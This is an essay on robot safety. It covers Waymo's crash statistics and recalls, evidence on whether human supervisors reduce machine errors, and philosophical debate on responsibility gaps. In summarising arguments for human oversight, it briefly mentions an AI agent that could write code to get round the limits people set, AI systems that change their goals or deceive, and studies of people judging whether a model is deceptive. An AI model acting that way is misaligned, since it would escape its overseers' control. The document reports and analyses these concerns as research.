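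The same article reviews 78 crashes of driverless Waymos between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in 24 more, another road user hit it from a different direction. Nothing hit the Waymo in two others, including the one near the bridge, and Understanding AI found fault mixed or unclear in only the remaining four. The review relies mostly on Waymo's own accounts, so it is weaker evidence than the crash rates, but it is consistent with them. It also suggests that these cars' typical mistake is to stop when they should keep moving. In Arizona, for example, a Waymo ran over the foot of a teenager who had climbed out while it was moving, then stayed on the foot for more than eight minutes.

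### Deaths are harder to compare

Waymo's driverless cars were in no fatal crash during the 50 million miles of the IIHS study, but that is a short distance for measuring deaths. If the true rate is *r* fatal crashes per mile, the chance of having none in *n* miles is e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3. Over 50 million miles, that corresponds to 6 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, so any rate up to about 6 is compatible with the absence of fatal crashes in the study.

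Human drivers in the same places were in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles. If Waymo's cars had the same fatal crash rate, they would have had about a one-in-three chance of having no fatal crashes. At nearly three times that rate, the chance would still have been 5%.

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra, who later worked on RAND's model of early release, and her colleague Susan Paddock used the same reasoning to estimate how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. At the time, US traffic crashes killed about 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. Kalra and Paddock calculated that driverless cars would need to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they had a lower death rate. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take more than twelve years to do that.

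Waymo has now driven that far. Its total grew by 50 million miles in the three months to June 2026, according to Clubic (2026), so it must have passed 275 million early in July. But the estimate requires that nobody die over that distance, and people have died in crashes involving Waymo's cars. Westword counted three fatal collisions by August 2026 and reported that the Waymo was not considered at fault in any of them. In two, human drivers hit an empty Waymo from behind, once in standing traffic and once as it slowed to turn into a car park. The car park crash appears to be the one that Arizona Daily Star (2026) describes, in which a motorcyclist hit the Waymo, fell into the road and died after a passing car ran over him and drove away. The third involved a jaywalking pedestrian. FOX 4's *Pedestrian struck by 2 vehicles, including Waymo* reports a death in Dallas that fits that description.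 A car hit a man who was crossing outside a crosswalk and pushed him into a Waymo coming the other way.

Waymo did not cause these deaths, but the human figure of 2.2 also includes drivers who did nothing wrong, so a fair comparison has to count such crashes for both or for neither. At the human rate, a fleet would be in about six fatal crashes over 271 million miles. Waymo's cars have been in three, but a fleet no safer than human drivers would be in three or fewer about 15% of the time. If Waymo's cars stay at half the human rate, they will need roughly 550 million miles for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. At the pace of spring 2026, they would reach that total late in 2027.

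Serious injuries are more common than deaths, and the evidence on them is better. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death, about three where human drivers would have had 58. It waits for a police report before assigning a crash to this category, so the count may rise. Even so, it would be surprising if cars that caused so few disabling injuries killed as many people as human drivers do, unless they were prone to some rare kind of disaster that has not yet occurred.

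### Situations that seldom come up

An average crash rate mostly reflects ordinary driving. A car could make a million left turns safely and still do something terrible the first time it reaches a flooded road. Waymo replies that its fleet drives millions of miles a week, so it often encounters situations that a single driver might see once in a lifetime, and that its crash rate could not be so low if it handled them badly. This is a good answer for situations that come up every few million miles on roads the cars already use, but a poor one for situations that are rarer or that first appear when the company starts using a new kind of road.

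Freeways are an example of the second kind. Waymo began freeway rides in California in November 2025. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) reports that Waymo paused them in May 2026 after cars tried to drive through construction sites, recalled 3,800 vehicles in June, and resumed the rides in July. NHTSA warned in the recall notice that the software might let a car enter a closed construction zone and "continue driving at speed". The three cars near Burlingame entered a closed zone in November, after Waymo had returned to the freeways. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that the state called the cars an "imminent hazard".

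These incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so crash rates do not include them. But a car that drives through a construction zone at freeway speed can kill several workers at once. In another recall, NHTSA (2026) described software that could let a car slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads. Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, defends the overall safety record, but he said of such cars in WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026) that "many times, it can't understand context". Most people can see that cones and a crew in bright jackets mean the lane is closed, even if the cones are in an odd place.

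The good results on city streets are still valid, but these failures mean that a low average is weak evidence about the worst thing the car might do.

### One fault in three thousand cars

Human drivers make mistakes more or less independently, but thousands of cars that run the same software can start making the same mistake in the same week. This happened with Waymo's cars in the autumn of 2025, when they misread school buses' signals.

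American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. Waymo's cars had long had a feature that moves them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. On 20 August 2025 the company released software that changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted, attributes a new error to the combination of this software and the older feature. A car would slow or stop for a school bus, wrongly classify itself as blocking the bus, and drive on while the stop arm was still out.

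All 3,067 cars in the recall had the fault. Waymo found the cause in October and installed a fix across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. If the fleet kept to its average pace for those months, it drove close to 30 million miles between the wide release in mid-September and the end of the repair. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions connected with the fault. Austin's school district counted 19 cases of Waymos passing its buses and asked the company to stop driving at the times students usually get on and off, as Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, noted in a letter to Waymo. A student was crossing the street in one of the 19 cases.

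The fix may not have worked. Most of the incidents NHTSA was reviewing happened after Waymo said the repair was complete, so in November 2026 the agency opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to check whether the repair was effective. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports Waymo's response that it has made "significant improvements" and has received no citations since March 2026.

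That is encouraging, but citations are a poor measure of how often the cars break the rule. The first known incident, on 22 September 2025, did not lead to a citation. Schools are also closed for much of the summer, so part of the period since March provides little evidence. NHTSA will need to know how often the cars encountered a stopped bus and how often they waited.

People also illegally pass stopped school buses. On 12 January 2026, after the fix, a Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus and then passed it because a remote assistant had wrongly answered its query about the bus's signals. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), from the NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents, mentions five other vehicles that passed the bus during the same stop. No software update could have corrected those drivers. Because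 a fleet shares its software, an error can spread to every car, but the company can also correct it everywhere within two weeks, provided that it has understood the error.

Shared software does weaken the statistics, however, because the confidence intervals given earlier assume that crashes are independent. If a bad release can cause dozens of crashes in a week, the past rate is a less reliable guide to next year than those intervals suggest, even if the figures are correct. A similar failure occurred in Wuhan, China, in April 2026, when robotaxis run by Baidu's Apollo Go suddenly stopped all over the city, including on freeways. Understanding AI reports that several crashes seem to have followed. A city with a few hundred robotaxis could cope with such a failure, but it would be much more serious in a city where most cars ran the same software, which is also where driverless cars would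 save the most lives.

Companies can reduce this risk by sending each release to a small part of the fleet first and waiting before releasing it to the rest. Waymo already releases software in stages, but according to its recall report, the first known school-bus incident happened on 22 September, after the company had widely deployed the faulty release. Either the first cars to receive it met too few school buses to reveal the fault, or nobody noticed their mistakes. A slower release would catch more of these faults, but it would also delay repairs and improvements.

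### Companies that publish no mileage

The good results are for Waymo's cars. Federal rules require every company to report its crashes but not its mileage, which is needed to calculate a crash rate. A company with a poor record has a reason to withhold its mileage. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* notes that Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator that voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage.

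Cruise's cars were in 41 of the driverless crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted as possibly reportable, nearly all of them in 2023. Waymo had 16 such crashes that year, over 9.1 million miles. The federal data cannot show whether Cruise's cars were more dangerous or simply drove further. Cruise stopped driverless service in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path.

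The same problem applies to the companies operating now. Tesla reported two injury crashes from its robotaxi service in July 2025 and none between August and mid-March 2026, but it removes nearly all the important details from its reports, including the account of what happened. Apollo Go announced in February 2026 that it had driven more than 118 million miles without drivers, but the Chinese government publishes no crash data. Steven Shladover, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Understanding AI that censors there remove the public's posts about robotaxis crashing or getting into trouble.

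Teoh and colleagues want every company to report its mileage in a standard form, by month and place, with separate totals for supervised and driverless driving. They also warn that three people reading hundreds of crash reports by hand cannot keep up with fleets growing this fast. Their proposal would cost little, since the companies already know how far their cars have driven. Until regulators adopt something like it, the claim that driverless cars are safer than people can be made about only one company.

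### From city streets to other robots

Even Waymo's results do not extend far beyond the conditions in which they were collected. Teoh and colleagues caution that they may not hold in cities Waymo enters later. Waymo's trouble on freeways involved the same software system, on a type of road that most people find simpler than a city street.

The record probably applies best to a similar vehicle on the same streets, such as a delivery van using the same software, though a heavier van would need longer to brake. It applies much less well to robots that do other work. Waymo's cars follow detailed maps the company prepared in advance, and on most city streets they can stop without putting anyone in great danger when their software can't interpret a situation. A surgical robot that stops halfway through an operation may kill the patient. A care robot works among furniture that moves from day to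 day and people who may fall on it, and an autonomous weapon operates against an enemy who is trying to deceive its sensors.

The method does carry over to other robots. Someone has to count how often the robot does the job and how often it fails, then compare its failure rate with that of people doing the same job in similar conditions. For many robots, these counts will stay small for years. If a surgical robot completed 500 operations without a death, the arithmetic used for Waymo's first 50 million miles would show only that its death rate was probably below six in a thousand. If one patient in a thousand dies when human surgeons do that operation, the robot could still be several times as dangerous.

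## Does a human supervisor make a robot safer?

A rule that people should always keep some control over machines is sound only if those people prevent more harm than they cause. Supervisors miss many of a robot's errors and occasionally add their own. Some writers defend the rule by arguing that the danger grows as people give up more control. After a driverless car has driven into a closed construction zone, for example, the obvious remedy is to put someone on board who can stop it.

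### The argument from ceded control

Mitchell and colleagues base their 2025 case against fully autonomous software agents on this idea. By an agent they mean a program that makes plans to fit its circumstances in a setting where outcomes are uncertain, such as one that organises meetings. They rank agents by how much the AI model inside the program controls:

| Level | What the AI model does | What people still control |
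|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Produces output that does not affect the program's course | Everything |
| Router | Chooses between branches of the program | How each function works |
| Tool call | Determines how functions run | What functions the program carries out |
| Multi-step agent | Chooses which steps to take, and whether to go on | What functions exist |
| Fully autonomous agent | Writes new code and runs it | Nothing |

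Their case against building the top level runs roughly as follows:

1. The more control people hand over to an agent, the greater the risk to people.
2. An agent that can write and run any code could get round the limits people set for it, so building one means handing over all control.
3. Agents with less autonomy offer a better balance of benefit and risk, and full autonomy adds no clear benefit.
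4. Developers should therefore not build fully autonomous agents.

To support the first premise, Mitchell and colleagues collected product marketing, industry surveys, case studies and news reports. They then considered how the benefits and risks for 14 values, such as safety, privacy and efficiency, would change as agents became more autonomous. They concluded that risks to safety, security and privacy rise with autonomy, while the benefits for efficiency and several other values can rise too. They did not compare accident rates at different levels of autonomy. Their evidence is mostly reasoning about how things could go wrong, for example that several steps, each harmless alone, might combine into a harmful plan. They mention surgical robots and missile systems only briefly, as cases where a failed safeguard could kill someone.

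Their main historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the error. This shows what human judgement can add, but those people had a second source of information and enough time to consult it, and many robot supervisors have neither.

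The other premises are also harder to defend for robots. The second hardly applies to a driverless taxi, which runs only the code its engineers gave it. The third is false for a blind passenger, who gets no use from a car that a driver must supervise.

In *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025) defend a similar conclusion, but they call AI "fully autonomous" only if it develops its own objectives without responsible human oversight. A taxi that adapts to traffic on the way to a set destination is one level lower. The gravest of their 12 arguments is that an AI system that changed its goals could threaten humanity, and others concern deception and prejudice that AI systems pick up from human data. They consider weapons an existential threat even at the taxi's level of autonomy if no responsible human oversees them. They cite Mitchell and colleagues for the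 link between autonomy and risk, so their agreement on that point adds little independent support.

Both papers recommend human oversight, but neither measures how much harm it prevents.

### Why supervising a machine is difficult

Psychologists knew long before driverless cars that people have trouble supervising reliable machines. Bainbridge described the problem in industrial plants in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Engineers automate a plant partly because they consider its operators slow and unreliable. But they only know how to automate the easier tasks, so they always leave the hardest ones to the operators, along with the job of watching the machine.

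People are bad at sustained monitoring. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happened on it. She concludes that plants need automatic alarms to detect rare faults, which leaves the problem of who will notice a broken alarm. Managers sometimes make operators keep a log to keep them attentive, but people can write down numbers without taking them in.

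An operator who notices a fault also needs time to understand it. Bainbridge mentions that people who controlled plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who has to take over suddenly doesn't get this preparation and may also be out of practice. And if the engineers chose a computer because it can process more information, faster, than a person, the operator can't check its decisions as it makes them, only whether the results look acceptable.

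Bainbridge thought a person could handle a failure if the plant could safely run for several minutes while they worked out what was wrong. If a failure would develop within seconds, she thought the plant needed a reliable automatic response, and that it should not be built if engineers couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable. Her advice gives some support to both sides of the dispute about robots, because it rules out relying on a supervisor for split-second decisions and also rules out building some machines at all.

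A supervisor who is alert and has time to think may still defer to the machine because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and stop checking it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45%. Experience reduced the effect but did not remove it. People also defer to physical robots. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* mentions students who followed a robot away from the fire exits in a simulated emergency.

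Two of the researchers who argued for human control in 2025 have since become much more worried about how well it works. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) describe people approving a software agent's requests one after another until they stop paying attention to them. In their words, "oversight degrades the overseer". They still want people to supervise agents, but with tools and working conditions that suit human attention. They consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, and reply that someone using a search engine only has to judge the results, while an agent's supervisor has to follow a plan with many steps as the agent carries it out. Supervising a robot is more like supervising an agent, often with less time.

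Drivers who supervise a car also react later than drivers who steer it. In *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) tested 48 people in a driving simulator at the University of Leeds. The participants drove through a town at 30 mph, sometimes by hand and sometimes with their hands off the wheel while a system steered and kept the speed. Pedestrians walked towards the road, and oncoming cars signalled a turn across the driver's path. The researchers had warned everyone that the system could not detect these hazards. Most people reacted before the pedestrian or car became a danger when they were driving by hand, but tended to react only afterwards when they were supervising. Earlier simulator studies found no major difference in how well people perceive hazards in the two conditions, so the delay may come more from slowness to act on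 a hazard than from failure to see it.

Some errors are also hard to correct after the driver has noticed them. In *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, 32 people supervised a simulated Level 2 car that reached the limit of its abilities in a bend. None of them kept it out of the oncoming lane. In another test, the car braked for no reason, and 25 of the 32 failed to override it by pressing the accelerator, although half of the group had received the information a car manual provides.

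### Supervisors on the road

Researchers at Volvo Cars tested whether drivers would step in if a car that had been driving well suddenly failed. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018), 76 people each supervised a car on a test track for 30 minutes before meeting an obstacle. The car followed another at up to 70 km/h and appeared to drive itself, but a safety driver was controlling it from the back seat. The researchers had told participants that they had to intervene when necessary, and had given objects in the lane as an example. Sixty participants had classroom training, and anyone who kept looking away from the road got a warning. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues later analysed the same drives in more detail in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (2021).

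After half an hour the car in front swerved, revealing either a garbage bag or an inflatable car about 60 metres ahead and leaving participants roughly three seconds to act. The test car neither braked nor warned them, and 21 of the 76 (28%) hit the object while looking at it. Some never put their hands on the wheel. Thirty participants had been told to keep their hands there throughout, but this made no difference to how they responded. Everyone who crashed had reported high trust in the car's ability to handle the object, and 95% said afterwards that they had expected it to act.

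The other 55 drivers avoided the object, which a car with no supervisor would have hit every time. Supervision therefore made this car much safer but did not prevent every crash. The percentage may not apply to ordinary roads. The participants knew they were on a test track with staff in the back seat, which may have made them too relaxed. But they had used the car for only half an hour. Someone whose car has driven them to work for a year without a mistake has more reason to expect it to brake.

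On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car with a safety driver at the wheel killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly identified her or predicted where she was going. The safety driver was looking down towards her phone until about a second before the crash, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

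The car approached the site at 45 mph, and at that speed it covers about 110 metres in 5.6 seconds, much more than it needs to stop. TechSpot's *NTSB blames human error in fatal Uber collision with pedestrian* reports the investigators' view that an attentive operator would probably have had enough time to detect the pedestrian. This death is therefore partly evidence for supervision, since a person doing the job properly could well have prevented it. But Uber had designed the system not to use emergency braking to soften a collision, and relied on the operator instead, without making sure that she was watching. The NTSB criticised the company for inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of its operators and a failure to deal with their complacency.

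In Austin on 12 January 2026, a remote assistant's mistake led an empty Waymo to pass a school bus it had correctly stopped for. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, the Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. Its software prompted the assistant, in Novi, Michigan, to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", although the red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out, and the car then passed the bus without a crash.

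Waymo does not publish how many such questions its remote assistants answer correctly, so one wrong answer doesn't show how often they are wrong. Removing them also wouldn't have solved Waymo's problem with school buses. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported at least two dozen violations in Austin by late January, and Waymo attributed the earlier ones to a software fault in its own recall report. But the case does involve a risk that the argument from ceded control leaves out, namely that a person with authority over a robot can turn a safe action into a dangerous one.

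### A simple model of supervision

Suppose that a robot errs in a share *e* of its actions. A supervisor stops a share *c* of the errors, but also spoils a share *f* of the actions that would have been correct. Without the supervisor, the error rate is *e*. With the supervisor, it is the errors that get through plus the correct actions that the supervisor spoils:

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

This is lower than *e* only if *ec* > (1 − *e*)*f*. In words, the supervisor has to stop more errors than they introduce. Take a supervisor who stops 60% of errors and spoils 1% of correct actions, so *c* = 0.6 and *f* = 0.01. The results over 10,000 actions depend heavily on the robot:

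| | Robot errs in 5% of actions | Robot errs in 0.1% of actions |
|---|---|---|
| Errors without a supervisor | 500 | 10 |
| Errors the supervisor stops | 300 | 6 |
| Correct actions the supervisor spoils | 95 | 100 |
| Errors with a supervisor | 295 | 104 |

The same supervisor, working equally well, cuts the worse robot's errors by about two-fifths but makes the better robot err ten times as often. The supervisor prevents as many errors as they cause when *e* = *f*/(*c* + *f*), or about 1.6%. A better robot has fewer errors to stop and more correct actions for the supervisor to spoil, so supervision that helped a prototype can become harmful as the robot improves.

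Counting errors treats them all as equally bad, but they seldom are. If a missed error does *H* times as much harm as a needless intervention, supervision reduces total harm when *ecH* > (1 − *e*)*f*. For the better robot, *H* must exceed 0.00999 ÷ 0.0006, or about 17. Hitting a child is far more than 17 times as bad as stopping for no reason on a quiet street, so even a very reliable robot may benefit from a supervisor there. The answer can change if the intervention is dangerous. Stopping suddenly on a freeway may kill someone, and telling a stationary car to pass a school bus creates the danger the supervisor should prevent.

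The model overestimates supervisors in one respect, because it assumes that they stay equally alert whatever the robot does. If Bainbridge is right, *c* will fall as the robot gets better, since a person who almost never sees an error stops looking for one. If the better robot's supervisor stopped only 20% of errors, *H* would have to be about 50 instead of 17. Inattentive supervisors probably also intervene less when nothing is wrong, which lowers *f*. A supervisor who is asleep has *c* = 0 and *f* = 0, and does not change the error rate.

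In the model, the robot is also the same with or without a supervisor, but Uber left out a safeguard because it had an operator. A supervisor who stops 60% of errors and never introduces new ones still lets 40% through. If relying on that supervisor leads designers to accept a robot that makes more than 2.5 times as many errors, more errors get through than with the safer robot working alone.

Nobody can choose between these cases without measuring *c* and *f*. *READY or Not* (2026), which proposes a way to assess software agents before companies deploy them, treats the success rate of human review as something to measure or state openly as an assumption. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi suggest, among other methods, planting known errors and counting how many the supervisor catches. The Volvo experiment in effect did this with a robot, and found a *c* of about 0.72 for one kind of error after half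 an hour. Planting errors would be harder on a public road, but companies could test their safety drivers and remote assistants in simulators.

### Experiments on people working with AI

There is much more evidence on people who make judgements with the help of AI. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone and how well the two did together. To compare different tasks, the paper expressed the differences in standard deviations.

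On average, people and AI together did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The effect of combining them depended on which was better. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination did 0.46 better than either alone, but where the AI outperformed people, adding a person made the results 0.54 worse than the AI's alone.

In one experiment, people detecting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they managed only 69%. When the task was identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI. Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average.

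In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, so these systems resemble a robot whose supervisor approves each action. But about 85% of the results come from tasks in which people picked from a fixed set of options, which is very different from watching a machine move. Results also varied widely between experiments. And average accuracy can miss what matters most about a supervisor, who might lower it slightly but still prevent the one error that would have killed someone.

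These experiments all predate the second half of 2023, so they are out of date as a guide to what AI can do. AI has since overtaken people at many more tasks, which should put those tasks among the ones where involving a person makes the results worse. More recent studies have not found an easy way to avoid this. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), combining human and AI judgements improved accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points over AI alone. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the items, which limited how much any combination could improve accuracy.

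Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, provide figures that fit the model of supervision closely. They asked 416 people to judge 3,957 items, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe or whether a model was being deceptive, and used the most common answer from three people on each item. The AI model was right on 65.3% of items. On 12.7% of all items, people working without help were right and the AI was wrong, while on 15.5% the people were wrong and the AI was right. These percentages correspond to *ec* and (1 − *e*)*f* in the model. Letting people overrule the AI whenever they disagreed would therefore have lowered accuracy by 2.8 points, to 62.5%. Someone who always knew which to believe would have been right on 78% of items.

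Shi and colleagues compared these people with others who had seen suggested answers from an AI model. People without suggestions were right on 36.7% of the items that the AI got wrong, while people with suggestions were right on only 20.6%. They also disagreed less often with the AI's correct answers, so *f* fell from about 24% to 16%, and overall accuracy hardly changed. Automation bias would produce this pattern, because it makes people agree with the machine more often whether or not it is right. The comparison was not a controlled test of the suggestions, so other differences between the groups may have contributed. The researchers also chose tasks on which both people and AI make many mistakes, whereas a supervisor would have much less to correct in a taxi that errs once in thousands of actions.

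### Where a supervisor protects people

A supervisor is most useful for errors that develop slowly and that a person recognises more easily than the robot does. Driving into a closed construction zone is an example, since a driver can usually see the cones early enough to stop. A safety driver would probably have prevented most of Waymo's incidents of this kind. A remote assistant responsible for forty cars might not have noticed them unless the cars' software had sent an alert requesting help. NASA's Mars rover engineers are in an even better position than a safety driver, because they check the plan in a virtual copy before the rover moves.

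A safety driver has much less to offer a Waymo on ordinary city streets. In the IIHS study, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles. A driver who prevented 60% of them would save about 0.77 per million miles. To make the car safer overall, the driver would have to cause fewer than one crash every 1.3 million miles by braking or steering when the car was already doing the right thing. Even 60% is optimistic, since in most of the serious crashes another road user hit the Waymo, often from behind. A safety driver might still be worth having if they prevented a rare disaster that has not yet shown up in the figures, but nobody has measured how likely they are to prevent one.

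A supervisor who has no realistic chance of stopping an error provides only the appearance of protection. A remote operator can't save a child who runs out from behind a parked car. An officer who approves targets faster than anyone could check them adds little protection. The column in The Straits Times argues that an illusion of control can be more dangerous than no control. That is true where designers rely on the supervisor and leave out other safeguards, as Uber did. Elsewhere, an ineffective supervisor may do no harm beyond the cost of their wages, though the public will think the robot is safer than it is.

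The premise that risk grows as people give up control therefore holds for robots only in some conditions. It supports keeping a person in charge of a robot that still errs often, or one whose rare errors are severe but develop slowly enough for the person to stop them. It doesn't justify preferring a Level 2 car to a Level 4 car that crashes less without help. A regulator who requires a supervisor should also require the company to show how many errors that person catches, especially since a supervisor may be blamed for an accident they could not have prevented.

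## Who is responsible when an unsupervised robot harms someone?

When a human driver kills a road worker, the police know whose conduct to examine first, but when a vehicle drives itself, they may find that everyone involved has a good excuse. Some philosophers call this a responsibility gap, meaning a harm for which someone should answer but nobody deserves blame. They think it is a reason not to use robots for work that can kill people, even if the robots would kill fewer people than humans do.

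The arguments are easier to compare using an invented crash, modelled on Waymo's construction-zone incidents but with a death added. A driverless taxi is carrying a sleeping passenger along a freeway at night. Wind has knocked over some of the cones that close a lane, and the taxi drives through the gap and kills a worker. The taxi's software had passed all the company's tests. It had learned to recognise closed lanes from recorded examples, so no engineer wrote a rule that sent the taxi through the gap.

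### The argument from the responsibility gap

Philosophers usually set two conditions on blame. The control condition is that the person could have acted differently and so changed what happened. The knowledge condition is that they knew the relevant facts, or should have known them. A driver whose well-maintained brakes suddenly fail lacks control, and a nurse who injects a drug that the factory mislabelled lacks knowledge. Neither excuse holds if the person was careless, so a driver who ignored a brake warning for months is still to blame when the brakes fail.

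In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias explains how these conditions normally apply to machines. The manufacturer specifies what a machine will do, and the operator accepts responsibility by using it on those terms. Someone who burns down their house with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory fits neither case. Matthias imagines a robot dog that discovers it can save battery power by galloping, and then runs into a small child. The manufacturer did not program the dog to gallop, and the parents only switched it on.

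Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies the idea to war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, for reasons of its own, and he considers who should stand trial. Put together, the two papers give this argument:

1. Nobody should use a robot for deadly work unless some person or machine would be responsible for its wrongful killings.
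2. People are responsible only for what they could control and foresee.
3. The designers of a robot that learns cannot foresee what it will do.
4. The people who send it out do not control what it does.
5. The robot itself cannot deserve blame or punishment.
6. So nobody would be responsible for its wrongful killings, and nobody should use it for deadly work.

Matthias does not draw this conclusion, because he thinks giving up learning machines is unrealistic. Sparrow argues for the ban, but he defends the first premise only for war. He believes that soldiers owe it to their enemies that at least someone is accountable for the decision to kill them, that grieving relatives are entitled to know who made that decision and why, and that courts could not deter war crimes if there were nobody to prosecute.

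The premise is less convincing for road traffic. People accept driving even though some deaths are nobody's fault, as when a healthy driver has a first heart attack at the wheel. Sparrow accepts blameless accidents in war, and objects only to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible. To extend his argument to driverless taxis, a critic would have to show that the deaths they cause would typically be nobody's fault, and explain why that would matter if fewer people died in total.

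Sparrow's gap also requires more autonomy than a taxi has. He compares existing autonomous weapons to artillery, which sometimes misses, though the officer who fires it is still responsible. The gap arises with machines that form and revise their own values and choose their targets for their own reasons. Matthias's version requires only that a machine's makers cannot predict its behaviour, so it is closer to the invented crash.

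### Could the designers have foreseen it?

Sparrow gives two reasons for excusing the programmers. They may have warned the buyer that the machine sometimes attacks the wrong target, in which case the buyer takes on the risk. If the machine learns from experience, blaming them for its choices would also be like blaming parents for what their adult children do. Matthias adds that engineers can test how a neural network behaves but cannot read what it has learned, and that a machine that learns by trial and error must make some errors.

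Neither of Sparrow's excuses helps a robotaxi company much. A company like Waymo both develops the software and operates the cars, so a warning from its developers to its operators doesn't shift responsibility to another firm. Waymo can also test each software release before installing it across the fleet, whereas the robot dog's behaviour changes while it is in use in the family's home. Tests will miss some faults, but the company decides how much to test.

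The designers also don't need to foresee the exact crash to be blamed for it. They could not have predicted this worker or this row of cones, but they know that freeways have construction zones and that software sometimes misreads them. Suppose the company's cars had already entered closed lanes, and a manager had resumed freeway service before engineers fixed the fault. The manager would have had both the knowledge and the control that blame requires. The real incidents of November 2026 resemble this case, since a recall notice had described that kind of failure months earlier.

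Responsibility is harder to assign when the company took every reasonable precaution and had no warning. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, accept that there may be nobody to blame in such cases, but deny that this makes the machine wrong to use. They compare robots with bridges. A society decides how reliable a bridge must be by weighing the cost of building it against the harm if it falls. If the bridge collapses in conditions it was supposed to withstand, the engineer, the inspector or the driver of an overweight lorry is to blame. If it collapses in a flood expected once in 300 years, the deaths may be nobody's fault, because a stronger bridge would have taken money from better uses.

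For some products, a single failure cannot show whether the maker met the standard. If regulators accept a malaria drug that causes hallucinations in one patient in 1,000, someone has to count the cases to find out whether the drug exceeds that rate. Likewise, a self-driving taxi that misreads traffic cones once may still meet the standard.

Simpson and Müller do not let a good average excuse everything. They adapt an example from the philosopher James Lenman, in which 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death:

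| Policy | Risk to each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| Halve everyone's risk | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| Move risk onto a minority | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| Help everyone unequally | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

Moving risk onto a minority saves more lives than halving everyone's risk, but it makes a million people five times as likely to die as before, and they could reasonably refuse. Nobody could object to halving everyone's risk on those grounds, because it makes everyone safer. Simpson and Müller conclude that an army may use killer robots only if the robots endanger the other side's civilians less than human soldiers would and the remaining risk is as low as technology allows.

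In the invented crash, then, a low overall crash rate would not be enough. The taxis would have to be safer than human drivers for road workers in particular, and published crash rates do not show whether they are. If a live feed of lane closures would have kept the taxi out of the closed lane, and the company omitted the feed to save money, then the company failed the second condition and someone there is to blame.

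Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, object that this assumes an agreed standard of reasonable care. Engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, but nobody has settled what it means for software whose behaviour depends on its manufacturer, programmers, data suppliers and users. This is a fair criticism of current law, but it is a much stronger reason to write standards than to ban the machines.

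### Did the people who sent it out control it?

A commander who sends out an autonomous weapon does not choose its targets, so Sparrow thinks it would be unfair to punish the commander for its choices. He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who make too many of their own decisions for a commander to control them fully but do not understand enough to bear the blame. He expects this to remain true of robots for the foreseeable future.

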